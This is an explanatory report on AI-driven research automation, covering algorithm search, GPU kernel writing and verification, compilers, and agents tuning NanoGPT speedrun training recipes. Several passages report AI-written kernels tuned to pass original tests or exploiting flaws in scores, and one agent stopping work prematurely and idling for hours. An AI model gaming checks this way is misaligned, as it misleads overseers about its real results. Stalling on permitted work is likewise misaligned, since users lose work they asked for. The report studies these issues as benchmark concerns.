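They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and estimate that a run costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt. The table compares the results with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training. The GPU kernels come from public competitions, and their times are in microseconds. TriMul is an operation in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and MLA decoding is part of how DeepSeek's models generate text.

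| Problem | Better | Best human | Best earlier AI | Without training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel, Nvidia A100 | Lower | 4,532 | | 9,220 | 2,198 |
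| TriMul kernel, Nvidia H100 | Lower | 1,371 | | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA decoding kernel, AMD MI300X | Lower | 1,654 | | 2,286 | 1,669 |

TTT-Discover also beat the best human entry in a past programming contest, with 567,062 points to 566,997, and improved a method for removing noise from measurements of single cells. It set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality, MLA decoding or packing circles into a square. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried.

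Training mattered most for the TriMul kernels. Without it, the model's best kernel on the H100 took almost four times as long as the best human one. But on Erdős's problem even the untrained model beat AlphaEvolve, so the evaluator and many attempts were enough to set a record there.

The mathematical records are proofs, since anyone can evaluate the formula on the published function and confirm the bound. The kernels ran faster and passed tests, but they were not proved correct. The competition's organizers thought the TriMul kernel used much the same strategy as the best human entries but executed it better. They warned that it stores some numbers at low precision, which the rules allowed but which might cause errors in full-scale use.

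### When the score comes from training runs

A program can prove that a multiplication method is correct, but nobody can prove in the same way that one learning algorithm is better than another. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, an example of automated search without such a proof.

Researchers usually design by hand the rule that reinforcement learning uses to update an agent. In DiscoRL, the rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's recent experience and outputs targets for updating the agent. The researchers trained many agents on Atari games with the current rule, used gradient descent to change the rule so that agents trained with it would earn more reward, and repeated the process. The final rule beat the leading human-designed rules on the Atari games and also did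 well on games that weren't used to develop it.

DiscoRL evaluates learning rules with a set of training runs, so the score varies with random starting conditions and the choice of games. This makes it closer to ordinary AI research than AlphaEvolve's mathematics is. It shows that automated search can find a better learning algorithm without an exact check, at least when each training run is small enough to repeat many times. Success on new games is better evidence for the rule than more Atari runs would be, but it doesn't show that the rule would work for large language models.

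### What a smaller count is worth

The check on a multiplication method is exact for the number of multiplications, but users want speed, which also depends on additions. Strassen's method as set out above has 18 additions and subtractions, so it takes about 7*n*^2.807 operations in total for large matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, give a total of about 8.19*n*^2.792 for an earlier version of the 48-multiplication method. By these formulas, it needs fewer operations than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about 38,000 rows. They also present a version with smaller rounding errors, which matter because chips round numbers while the algebraic check assumes exact ones. This version takes about 9.88*n*^2.792 operations, fewer than Strassen's only beyond ten billion rows. Both methods have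 more efficient arrangements of the additions, and because the exponents are so close, using them would change these crossover sizes a great deal.

The multiplication count is even less informative on real chips, which have circuits designed for the standard method and often take longer to move numbers in and out of memory than to multiply them. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Google's Gemini models by dividing ordinary matrix multiplications into better-sized pieces, not by using the 48-multiplication method.

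Theorists judge progress by the exponent for arbitrarily large matrices. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?* by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, the best proved exponent fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and stood at 2.371339 in August 2026. Humans proved every improvement. AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 method gives only 2.7925, and a method of that size would need 26 or fewer multiplications to beat the record. Searching for better small methods is unlikely to lower the exponent, because those improvements come from proofs about infinite families of methods. But the exponent is a poor measure of practical value, since the methods behind the record would be faster only for matrices far too large for any computer.

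Gains from automated search may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree. If the agent can reach a fraction *λ* of the possible improvements, the share that remains after it spends an amount *x* is

*λe*^(−*rx*) + (1 − *λ*),

where *r* is how fast it finds them. With *λ* = 0.3, at least 70 percent of the improvements remain however long the agent runs, until people or a better agent can reach them.

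The autocorrelation inequalities fit this only partly. On the first, AlphaEvolve lowered the human record by 0.0044, and later AI improvements lowered it by a total of 0.0024 more. On the second, AlphaEvolve raised the record by 0.007, and people then raised it by another 0.005. About six months after the original system, a later version of AlphaEvolve added 0.06 using models of the same generation. How much an agent can improve a record evidently depends on how people set up the search as well as on the model.

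### Who writes the evaluator

Each algorithm search needs its own evaluator, unlike a proof in Lean. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems, notes that the user typically provides it. The user also provides it in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), where a programmer configures the search for code that computes on encrypted data. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made mathematical discoveries and advised on how to state them.

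Estimates of the work involved differ widely. Google DeepMind says that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scores that best led to valid solutions. Perhaps a first evaluator takes hours to write, and most of the work is finding what it omits. Programs that exploit these omissions make this harder, because an apparent record may result from a flaw in the score.

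The search loop is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. If others can reproduce the search this easily, a lack of good evaluators is likely to limit progress more than limited access to the search software.

### How many problems have this form

No one has published a count of the open problems in machine learning that have a fully exact check, but AlphaEvolve's record suggests that such problems are rare even in computer engineering. Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering projects at Google, and none had a score that a proof could settle. The scheduling formula needed a simulator, two projects required timing code on real chips, and the circuit had to use less area and power as well as compute the right answer.

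Problems with exact scores mostly concern the arithmetic that neural networks run on, such as multiplication methods and circuit logic. Choosing an optimizer, a network design or a mixture of training data requires predicting how well a model will learn, which no formula can do. The success of algorithm search therefore supports the analogy with theorem proving for only a small part of AI research. A much larger part has scores that computers can measure but not prove, such as the running time of a kernel.

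## Writing faster GPU kernels and compilers

A graphics processor (GPU) runs tens of thousands of threads at once. A GPU kernel is a function that specifies the work of one thread, and every thread runs it on its own slice of the data. Training a neural network means launching long sequences of kernels that multiply matrices, add numbers, normalize the results and so on. A faster kernel therefore saves computing time even if the model stays the same.

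### Memory traffic and fusion

A GPU keeps most of its data in a large main memory, but its threads compute with numbers held in registers, which are tiny and very fast. For simple operations, moving a number between the two takes far longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a network adds a constant to each number in a long list and then replaces every negative result with zero. With one kernel for each operation, the work goes as follows:

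1. The addition kernel reads each number from main memory, adds the constant and writes the sum back.
2. The other kernel reads each sum from main memory, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and writes the result back.

When two operations run as separate kernels, each kernel reads every number from memory and writes the result back, which makes four memory transfers per number. A fused kernel does both operations while the number is in a register, so it needs only one read and one write. It does the same arithmetic in about half the time, because memory traffic limits the speed.

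Multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations on only 3*n*² numbers, so a good kernel reuses each number many times and is limited by arithmetic rather than by moving data. Engineers call such work compute-bound. Fusion mainly speeds up simpler operations, which are memory-bound.

The best-known fused kernel is FlashAttention, which people designed for attention, the operation that relates each token in a text to the others. It runs two to four times as fast as the standard version, according to *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, the network design that uses it, and that adapting it to Nvidia's Hopper chips took two years from the chips' release. Automation could shorten such delays.

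### Testing a kernel

A kernel writer usually starts with a slow program that already gives the right output, such as a few lines of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. This is an advantage over mathematics, where somebody has to translate the problem into Lean before a prover can start. In KernelBench, a program runs the new kernel and the PyTorch reference on five random inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs agree, it times both programs over repeated runs.

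The outputs don't have to match exactly, because computers round numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A correct kernel can therefore give a slightly different answer from the reference if it adds numbers in a different order, so the test has to allow some difference, called the tolerance. Developers disagree about how large it should be. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 0.001.

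Some bugs produce errors smaller than any workable tolerance. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes one in a normalization kernel from the FlagGems library. The kernel stores *r* = 1/√(*v* + *ε*), where *v* is a variance and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It should recover *v* by computing 1/*r*² − *ε*, but it adds *ε* instead of subtracting it. With *ε* = 0.00001, the result is too high by 0.00002. This error looks like rounding, but it always has the same sign and could build up over millions of training steps.

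Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from 41 software projects and found 82 bugs. They estimate that even an ideal tester could have caught only 47 of them. Some bugs appear only at values that random sampling almost never produces, such as an input exactly equal to a threshold. In other cases, the kernel reads leftover memory that happened to contain zeros during testing, or writes outside the array that the test inspects.

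A kernel can also fail on input sizes (shapes) that nobody tested. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a kernel that passed every official test at 5.73 times the baseline speed, but whose rounding errors were too large on other shapes. Fixing this cut the speedup to 4.17 times, although later versions built on the repaired kernel reached 15.20 times.

Timing also introduces errors. Because a GPU's clock speed varies and the first runs are often slow, *The FM Agent* raised the number of warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and timed runs from 10 to 128. The Amazon chips that Qu and colleagues used ran at a higher clock speed than those of the official test site, so kernels looked about 1.19 times as fast locally, a difference that extra runs do not correct.

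### From KernelBench to the results of 2026

KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete networks (Level 3). Its measure, fast_*p*, combines correctness and speed:

fast_*p* = (tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the reference) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model writes correct kernels for four tasks out of ten, with speedups of 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 3. Its fast_0 is 40 percent, its fast_1 is 20 percent and its fast_2 is 10 percent. The table shows fast_1, the share of tasks on which a model beat PyTorch.

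| Result | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch, February 2025, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| Best results at launch, with feedback over several attempts | 43% | 72% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026, best of five attempts without feedback | 52% | 65% | 32% |

At launch, DeepSeek-V3 did not produce a correct kernel for any of 34 convolutions (operations common in image models), even with 100 attempts per task, so it had no successes to learn from on those tasks. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 was writing correct kernels for 98 percent of tasks, and making kernels fast had become harder than making them correct.

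The last row of the table comes from a stricter test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues switched on TF32, a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication by slightly reducing precision, and added hidden inputs to catch kernels written to suit the original tests. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. (These averages are geometric means, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out.) On Level 2, the TF32 baseline alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88. Most of the apparent gain came from comparing kernels with a slower PyTorch setting than practitioners use. GPT-5.5 still averaged 1.63 on Level 2 in a 16-bit format, where PyTorch uses the fast matrix circuits by default, so some of its gains were real.

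Agents that can test and revise their kernels do better, though the average speedup can hide how few tasks improve. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent system with torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which already fuses many operations. The average speedups were 1.40, 1.15 and 1.07 on the three levels, but the medians were 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00. The largest speedup, 88.63, came from noticing that one matrix was diagonal, so scaling rows could replace a full multiplication. In 17 tasks the faster kernel used, or may have used, lower precision. If those count as no improvement, the averages fall to 1.14, 1.07 and 1.04.

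The strongest results come from SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's set of 235 problems taken from 124 real models. It compares a kernel's time *t* with the time *b* of an optimized PyTorch baseline and an estimate *m* of the minimum time that the hardware allows:

score = (*b* − *m*) / [(*t* − *m*) + (*b* − *m*)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. A score of 0.82 means the kernel has closed 78 percent of the gap between them. As of November 11, 2026, CompoundingKernel led the three public leaderboards it had entered, with mean scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91. Its kernels averaged 4.40 times the baseline speed over 209 problems, with a median of 3.78, so the high average is not due to a few outliers.

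### Training a kernel writer or searching with a general model

Some developers train language models specifically to write kernels. Kevin-32B and CUDA-L1 were both trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic tests of correctness and speed. Kevin-32B gets no reward for a kernel that relies on PyTorch for the computation. This kind of training is the closest counterpart to AlphaProof's, though the tests are a weaker check than Lean. TTT-Discover specialized further by training on a single kernel problem at a time.

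But Qu and colleagues report that, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the results that rival expert libraries or lead public leaderboards come from general models working inside a search program. Theorem proving went through the same shift from specialized to general models. These results don't show that training on kernels is useless, because the general models started out much stronger and may have been trained on similar tasks.

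CompoundingKernel used Claude Opus 5.5 throughout, without further training. For each problem, one agent reads an archive of all the correct kernels so far, including slow ones, then picks one and suggests a change. Other agents write and test the new versions. In one search, an agent replaced part of a kernel that ran at 9.71 times the baseline speed, and the new version ran at only 1.52 times. Two steps later, combining the new part with the best kernel so far produced one that reached 13.97 times, and kernels derived from that one eventually reached 27.36.

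This system beat a conventional tree search on 35 of 38 problems in equal time, mainly because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When both made the same number of attempts, it was ahead on only 15. Adding agents did not always increase the number of experiments. At one point agents were queuing for GPUs that were only about 13 percent busy, because each agent kept a GPU reserved while it compiled its code. A restart that fixed this and several smaller problems raised the number of kernels tested per hour by a factor of 3.6. Even checks that take little compute can hold up a search if the system around them is badly organized.

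#### Shallow gains

Other benchmarks test optimization more broadly. In GSO, agents try to speed up real software projects, and in AlgoTune they try to speed up numerical programs. Cunningham and Shetty note that on several such benchmarks, agents found surface-level speedups but no new algorithms. One of AlgoTune's largest gains, a factor of 142, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard linear algebra library. The speedup is real, but an engineer would probably have already made this change in code that mattered.

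CompoundingKernel's output is harder to dismiss as shallow, because its kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines and most use Blackwell instructions that standard libraries do not yet support for many operations. But returns diminished quickly, as Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model would predict. The first 2 percent of the kernels tested accounted for 81 percent of the total gain in score.

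AI laboratories also report gains from their own agents. According to METR, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the training of a "speculator", a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model can check them together. OpenAI says the resulting improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 percent. A speculator changes how the large model generates text, not just how fast each kernel runs. Companies have little reason to publish all their internal improvements, or their failures, so these reports are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed.

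### Compilers and the rewrites they apply

A compiler generates most of the kernels in a typical program, translating source code into instructions for a chip and trying to make the result fast. LLVM, which many programming languages use, does this in a series of passes that each apply one kind of rewrite. The order of the passes affects the result. For example, if one pass finds that a condition is always false, a later pass can delete the code that depends on it, but if the deleting pass runs first, that code stays. Twenty passes have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so researchers have long used automated search to find good ones.

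Halide, a system for image processing, and TVM, one for machine learning, let a program search over schedules in a similar way. The user describes what to compute, and the schedule determines the order of the work, the size of the blocks and which intermediate results to store. Both kinds of search are safer than letting a model write code freely, because every pass and schedule should preserve the program's meaning, apart from rounding. The search therefore only has to measure speed. But it can only combine changes that people have already built into the compiler.

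Language models can propose new rewrites, and a wrong one in a compiler may silently break many programs. For example, replacing (*x* × 2) / 2 with *x* is wrong in general. In 8-bit arithmetic, numbers wrap around at 256, so 200 × 2 gives 144, and dividing by 2 gives 72. The rewrite is valid if the original code marks the multiplication as never overflowing, because the compiler may then ignore inputs that would cause an overflow.

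LLVM collects thousands of such small rewrites in a component called InstCombine. *MetaphIR* (2026) reports that InstCombine grew from about 36,000 lines of code in version 12 to over 50,000 in version 22, and that automated methods now discover new rewrites at scale. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), which tests language-model agents on this work, explains that a new rewrite must be correct and must save time. Developers use a program called Alive2 to prove the rewrite correct, whereas a tool that predicts how many processor cycles the code will take gives only an estimate of whether it saves time.

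### Proofs that two programs agree

Alive2 performs translation validation, which compares code before and after a rewrite. It turns both versions into logical formulas, and a solver looks for an input on which the new code does something the original did not allow. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rewrite is correct for the case examined. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three limits of Alive2: the solver can run out of time on complex code, it handles only one number size at a time (32-bit or 64-bit, for example), and it checks only a fixed number of passes through a loop.

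Their system, Trivet, uses Lean to get around these limits. It generates the statement to prove and the routine parts of the proof, and a language model fills in the rest. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, and Lean checks whichever result comes first. Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites in a test set and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid rewrites that had a fixed number size and no loops. Trivet's success with loops is limited to a restricted class of them, but it shows that a language model can extend exact checks to more rewrites, as well as propose code to check.

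GPU kernels are harder to verify because thousands of threads run at once. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) introduced Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for such programs. It can verify matrix multiplications, convolutions and several kinds of attention. Vu and Tan's system, Racer, runs a kernel on symbols instead of numbers. If one program outputs (*x* + *y*)² and the other *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*², algebra software can subtract the two and confirm that the difference is zero for all inputs. Sometimes the software can't determine whether two outputs are equal, and Racer reports "Unknown". Volta detected only 9 of the 82 bugs that Racer found.

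*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for the whole proof. People first review a formal description of what each GPU instruction does. For each kernel, agents must then prove that no thread interferes with another's data and that the result equals the PyTorch reference. These proofs can catch errors that tests miss. For example, one missing line in a matrix multiplication can let a thread overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel may still pass every test because the threads happen to finish in the right order on the GPU used for testing.

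The strongest model in each experiment proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels and all five fused ones. Of ten kernels adapted from production software, nine passed. LARK rejected the tenth because two threads could access the same memory at the same time, though the conflict was harmless because the kernel discarded the value. LARK also rejected all 42 deliberately broken kernels. But most of the production kernels needed small changes that affected their meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, so the proofs apply only to the adapted versions.

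These proofs also leave some errors for testing to catch. LARK and Racer treat numbers as exact, so they can distinguish a wrong formula from a rounding error, but they do not show that the rounding errors are small enough. LARK does not rule out writing beyond the memory set aside for the output, and it rejects kernels with asynchronous operations, which let a chip move data while it computes. Qu and colleagues found that the formal tools they examined could not handle Blackwell's asynchronous matrix instructions. About 77 percent of CompoundingKernel's programs contain such instructions, so these proofs cannot yet cover many of the fastest kernels.

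### What a faster kernel is worth

A kernel can pass every check and still barely speed up the model that uses it. Poddar and colleagues reported speedups for both individual kernels and the whole program on 126 KernelBench tasks. In 37 of them, at least one kernel ran more than 3 percent faster on its own, but the whole program did not. In one of these, a kernel was 30.75 times as fast in isolation but left the whole program slightly slower. *Kernel Forge* (2026) found that the largest speedups are often in operations that take up little of the running time, while the operations that take the longest often already use well-tuned code. For this reason, *FastKernels* (2026) compares new kernels with those that production systems already use.

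AlphaEvolve's best-known kernel result shows how much the share of running time matters. It made one matrix multiplication kernel used for Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The kernel's share of the total follows by arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of training time that the kernel originally took. If it now runs 1.23 times as fast, the new total is

1 − *s* + *s*/1.23 = 0.99,

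which gives *s* ≈ 0.053. The kernel took about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5 percent. This is a rough estimate, because Google's figures are rounded. If the true saving was anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, the share was between about 3 and 8 percent.

A 1 percent saving would still be worth $1 million on a hypothetical $100 million training run, and later runs can benefit from the same kernel. Larger savings require improving many kernels. If the same 23 percent speedup applied to kernels that together took 80 percent of the training time, training would take about 15 percent less time.

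The hardware also limits how often such gains can repeat. SOL-ExecBench estimates that a perfect kernel would run at about 10 times the baseline speed on its first two leaderboards and 38 times on the third, which covers low-precision arithmetic. CompoundingKernel has reached average speedups of 4.04, 3.62 and 9.19 times. By these estimates, perfect kernels would be only about 2.5 to 4 times as fast as the ones it has found, unless someone discovers a way to compute the same outputs with less work.

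## Improving training recipes on small models

A faster kernel does the same training computation in less time, while a better training recipe lets a model learn equally well with less computation. The recipe includes the network's design, the batches of text, the optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights) and the learning rate, which sets how large those changes are. Researchers compare two recipes by training a model with each. For small models this takes minutes, so agents can do it thousands of times.

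### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 3.28 means a typical probability of *e*^−3.28, or about 3.8 percent. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* traces the target to Karpathy's copy of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, which reached that loss in 45 minutes. Contestants must keep the hardware and the target but may change the network, the optimizer and the kernels.

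Machines differ slightly in speed, so contestants rerun the current record on their own hardware and report only the difference. In METR's example, the official record was 86.10 seconds. On the contestant's hardware, the record took 86.74 seconds and the new version took 86.22, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A researcher at METR used Claude Code to help classify the records by where each idea came from. The speedups in the table multiply because each record builds on the one before.

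| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 times | Using the FlashAttention 3 library |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | Borrowing a pattern of skip connections from another kind of network |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6 times | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention |

METR also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21 out of the total 31, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One record gained 30 percent mainly by switching to a newly released PyTorch feature. Contributors invented only one of the ideas behind the first 20 records, but a third of those behind the later ones. They started by catching up with published research, so most of their inventions came after the easiest gains had been made.

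The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer that METR puts in its top category, "breakthrough". The update to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and it is usually much larger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon uses repeated matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly, to make the update about the same size in every direction, so that the model also learns in directions where other optimizers would change it little. In one version, each repetition replaces each direction's size *x* with 2*x* − 1.5*x*³ + 0.5*x*⁵. A size of 0.5 becomes 0.83 and then 0.999, and a size of 0.1 reaches 0.97 after four repetitions. Algebra is enough to show that Muon evens out the update, but finding out that this helps a model learn required training runs.

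Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 percent for three of them. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but similar to recent human ones. Nobody has published how many attempts failed.

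In June 2026 the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026). The 3 percent gain was about twice the largest of the earlier three. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next. Recursive also claims the best results on two other benchmarks, one for training on a fixed budget and one for GPU kernels.

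### How many runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses, partly because a random seed determines the model's starting weights. To allow for this noise, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the company Prime Intellect, requires a recipe's average loss over eight seeds to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe whose true average loss is 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand times. The 0.00141 margin is therefore 3.09 standard deviations of the average, which makes the standard deviation *σ* of a single run about 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09, or 0.0013.

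Suppose a researcher trains *n* models with an old recipe and *n* with a new one that lowers the expected loss by *δ*. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/*n*). To pass a one-sided 5 percent test, the measured difference has to exceed 1.645 of these deviations. To pass it 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.842. Setting *δ* equal to (1.645 + 0.842)*σ*√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

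*n* = 2(1.645 + 0.842)²(*σ*/*δ*)² ≈ 12.4(*σ*/*δ*)².

The last column of the table assumes that each run takes 86 seconds on one machine with eight GPUs.

| True improvement in loss | Relative to *σ* | Runs per recipe | Time for both recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 2 | 4 | 11 minutes |
| 0.0013 | 1 | 13 | 37 minutes |
| 0.00065 | 1/2 | 50 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.00013 | 1/10 | 1,237 | 2.5 days |

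Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A contestant can do 100 speedruns to test one small change, but repeating a month-long training run 100 times on the same machines would take more than eight years.

Testing many changes also makes the best one look better than it is. If an agent tries 100 recipes that are all as good as the old one, with a single run each, the best of them will look about 2.5*σ* better on average. METR saw this with two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both seemed to make progress on the speedrun, but the gains vanished when METR reran their final programs. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that improve small training runs, lists seven improvements, one of which is only a remeasurement of the starting recipe. Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds removes this bias, but it doesn't help if the agent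 has tuned the recipe to one particular set of validation text. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha raises this worry about running hundreds of experiments against the same data.

Agents need fewer training runs if they test both recipes on the same seeds. If the two losses have a correlation of *ρ* across seeds, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts 50 runs per recipe to about 13. In Prime Intellect's experiment, agents in 42 of about 100 agent runs found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss much less than switching seeds does, and several redesigned their tests around this. The method works best when the recipes are similar, because a seed that gives one recipe a lower loss may not do the same for a very different one.

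### Agents that run their own experiments

In March 2026 Karpathy described autoresearch, a setup in which a coding agent edits a training program, runs it and keeps the changes that lower the loss. He tried it on nanochat, his own code for training small chatbots. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. That count alone is weak evidence, because a test at the 5 percent significance level would pass about 35 of 700 useless changes. Stronger evidence comes from a later test on a larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that changes the agent found on a 12-layer model cut the training time of a 24-layer model by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. But adlrocha reports that some of the gains from one session did not hold up in the next, and that Karpathy himself called them fragile.

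Other systems mostly reuse known methods too. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents with separate roles improved three public recipes by applying known techniques, without human intervention during the search.

#### With access to human records

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports much larger experiments on the speedrun's optimizer track. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some numerical settings, and they compete for the fewest training steps instead of the least time. Two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks in May, making about 10,000 runs and using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990.

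The agents could read other people's submissions throughout and relied on them heavily. Claude's best recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon from an outside contributor. Claude found this variant only because the researchers had restarted it, which led it to look at the public submissions again. In one phase, the researchers required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

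The researchers also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In an early intervention, they told the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps. Claude sometimes declared the search exhausted and waited for instructions, losing about 22 hours this way in the first phase. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

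#### Without the internet

In August Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models and 153 runs, this time without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then people had claimed a record of 2,600 steps, which was still under review. An agent that reaches *s* steps has closed (3,290 − *s*)/690 of the gap between the starting recipe and the claimed record.

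| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days to best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. For most models, the researchers started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one. The difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance. *Prime Agent* (2026) compares the company's own software for running agents with the alternatives. Kimi K3 did 44 steps better with the company's software than with its own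 developer's, but that difference could also easily be chance.

GPT-5.5's results depended on the setting. In May, with two weeks to work and human submissions to read, it got down to 2,950 steps. In August, without internet access, it got down to only 3,234. The August run was also much shorter, so the lack of internet access may not explain the whole difference.

Almost all the models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. The best agents stood out by repeating borderline tests on more seeds, removing parts of the recipe that had stopped helping, and returning to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Weaker agents often rejected an idea after testing it on one seed, or because of a bug in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful normalization method this way.

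Muon is supposed to bring every direction of an update to the same size, and Kimi K3 found a way to do this more accurately, but it didn't improve training. The version of Muon it was working on uses the coefficients 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315 instead of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and leaves the directions with sizes from about 0.68 to 1.13. Kimi K3 found coefficients that brought every direction to almost exactly the same size, but when it trained a model with them, the loss rose from 3.28684 to 3.28895. That difference of 0.0021 could be noise if it came from one run per recipe. The result still showed that making the sizes more equal had no large benefit, which a proof about the formula could not have shown.

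#### Remembering or discovering

A model without internet access still knows what it learned in training. METR started some agents from a record set in November 2024 and found that they knew about later improvements. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one of them. This makes it hard to interpret any experiment that starts from an old record. In NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, agents had about 2.7 days and no internet, and Prime Intellect reports that they recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress. If the agents remembered some of the later records, they discovered even less than that.

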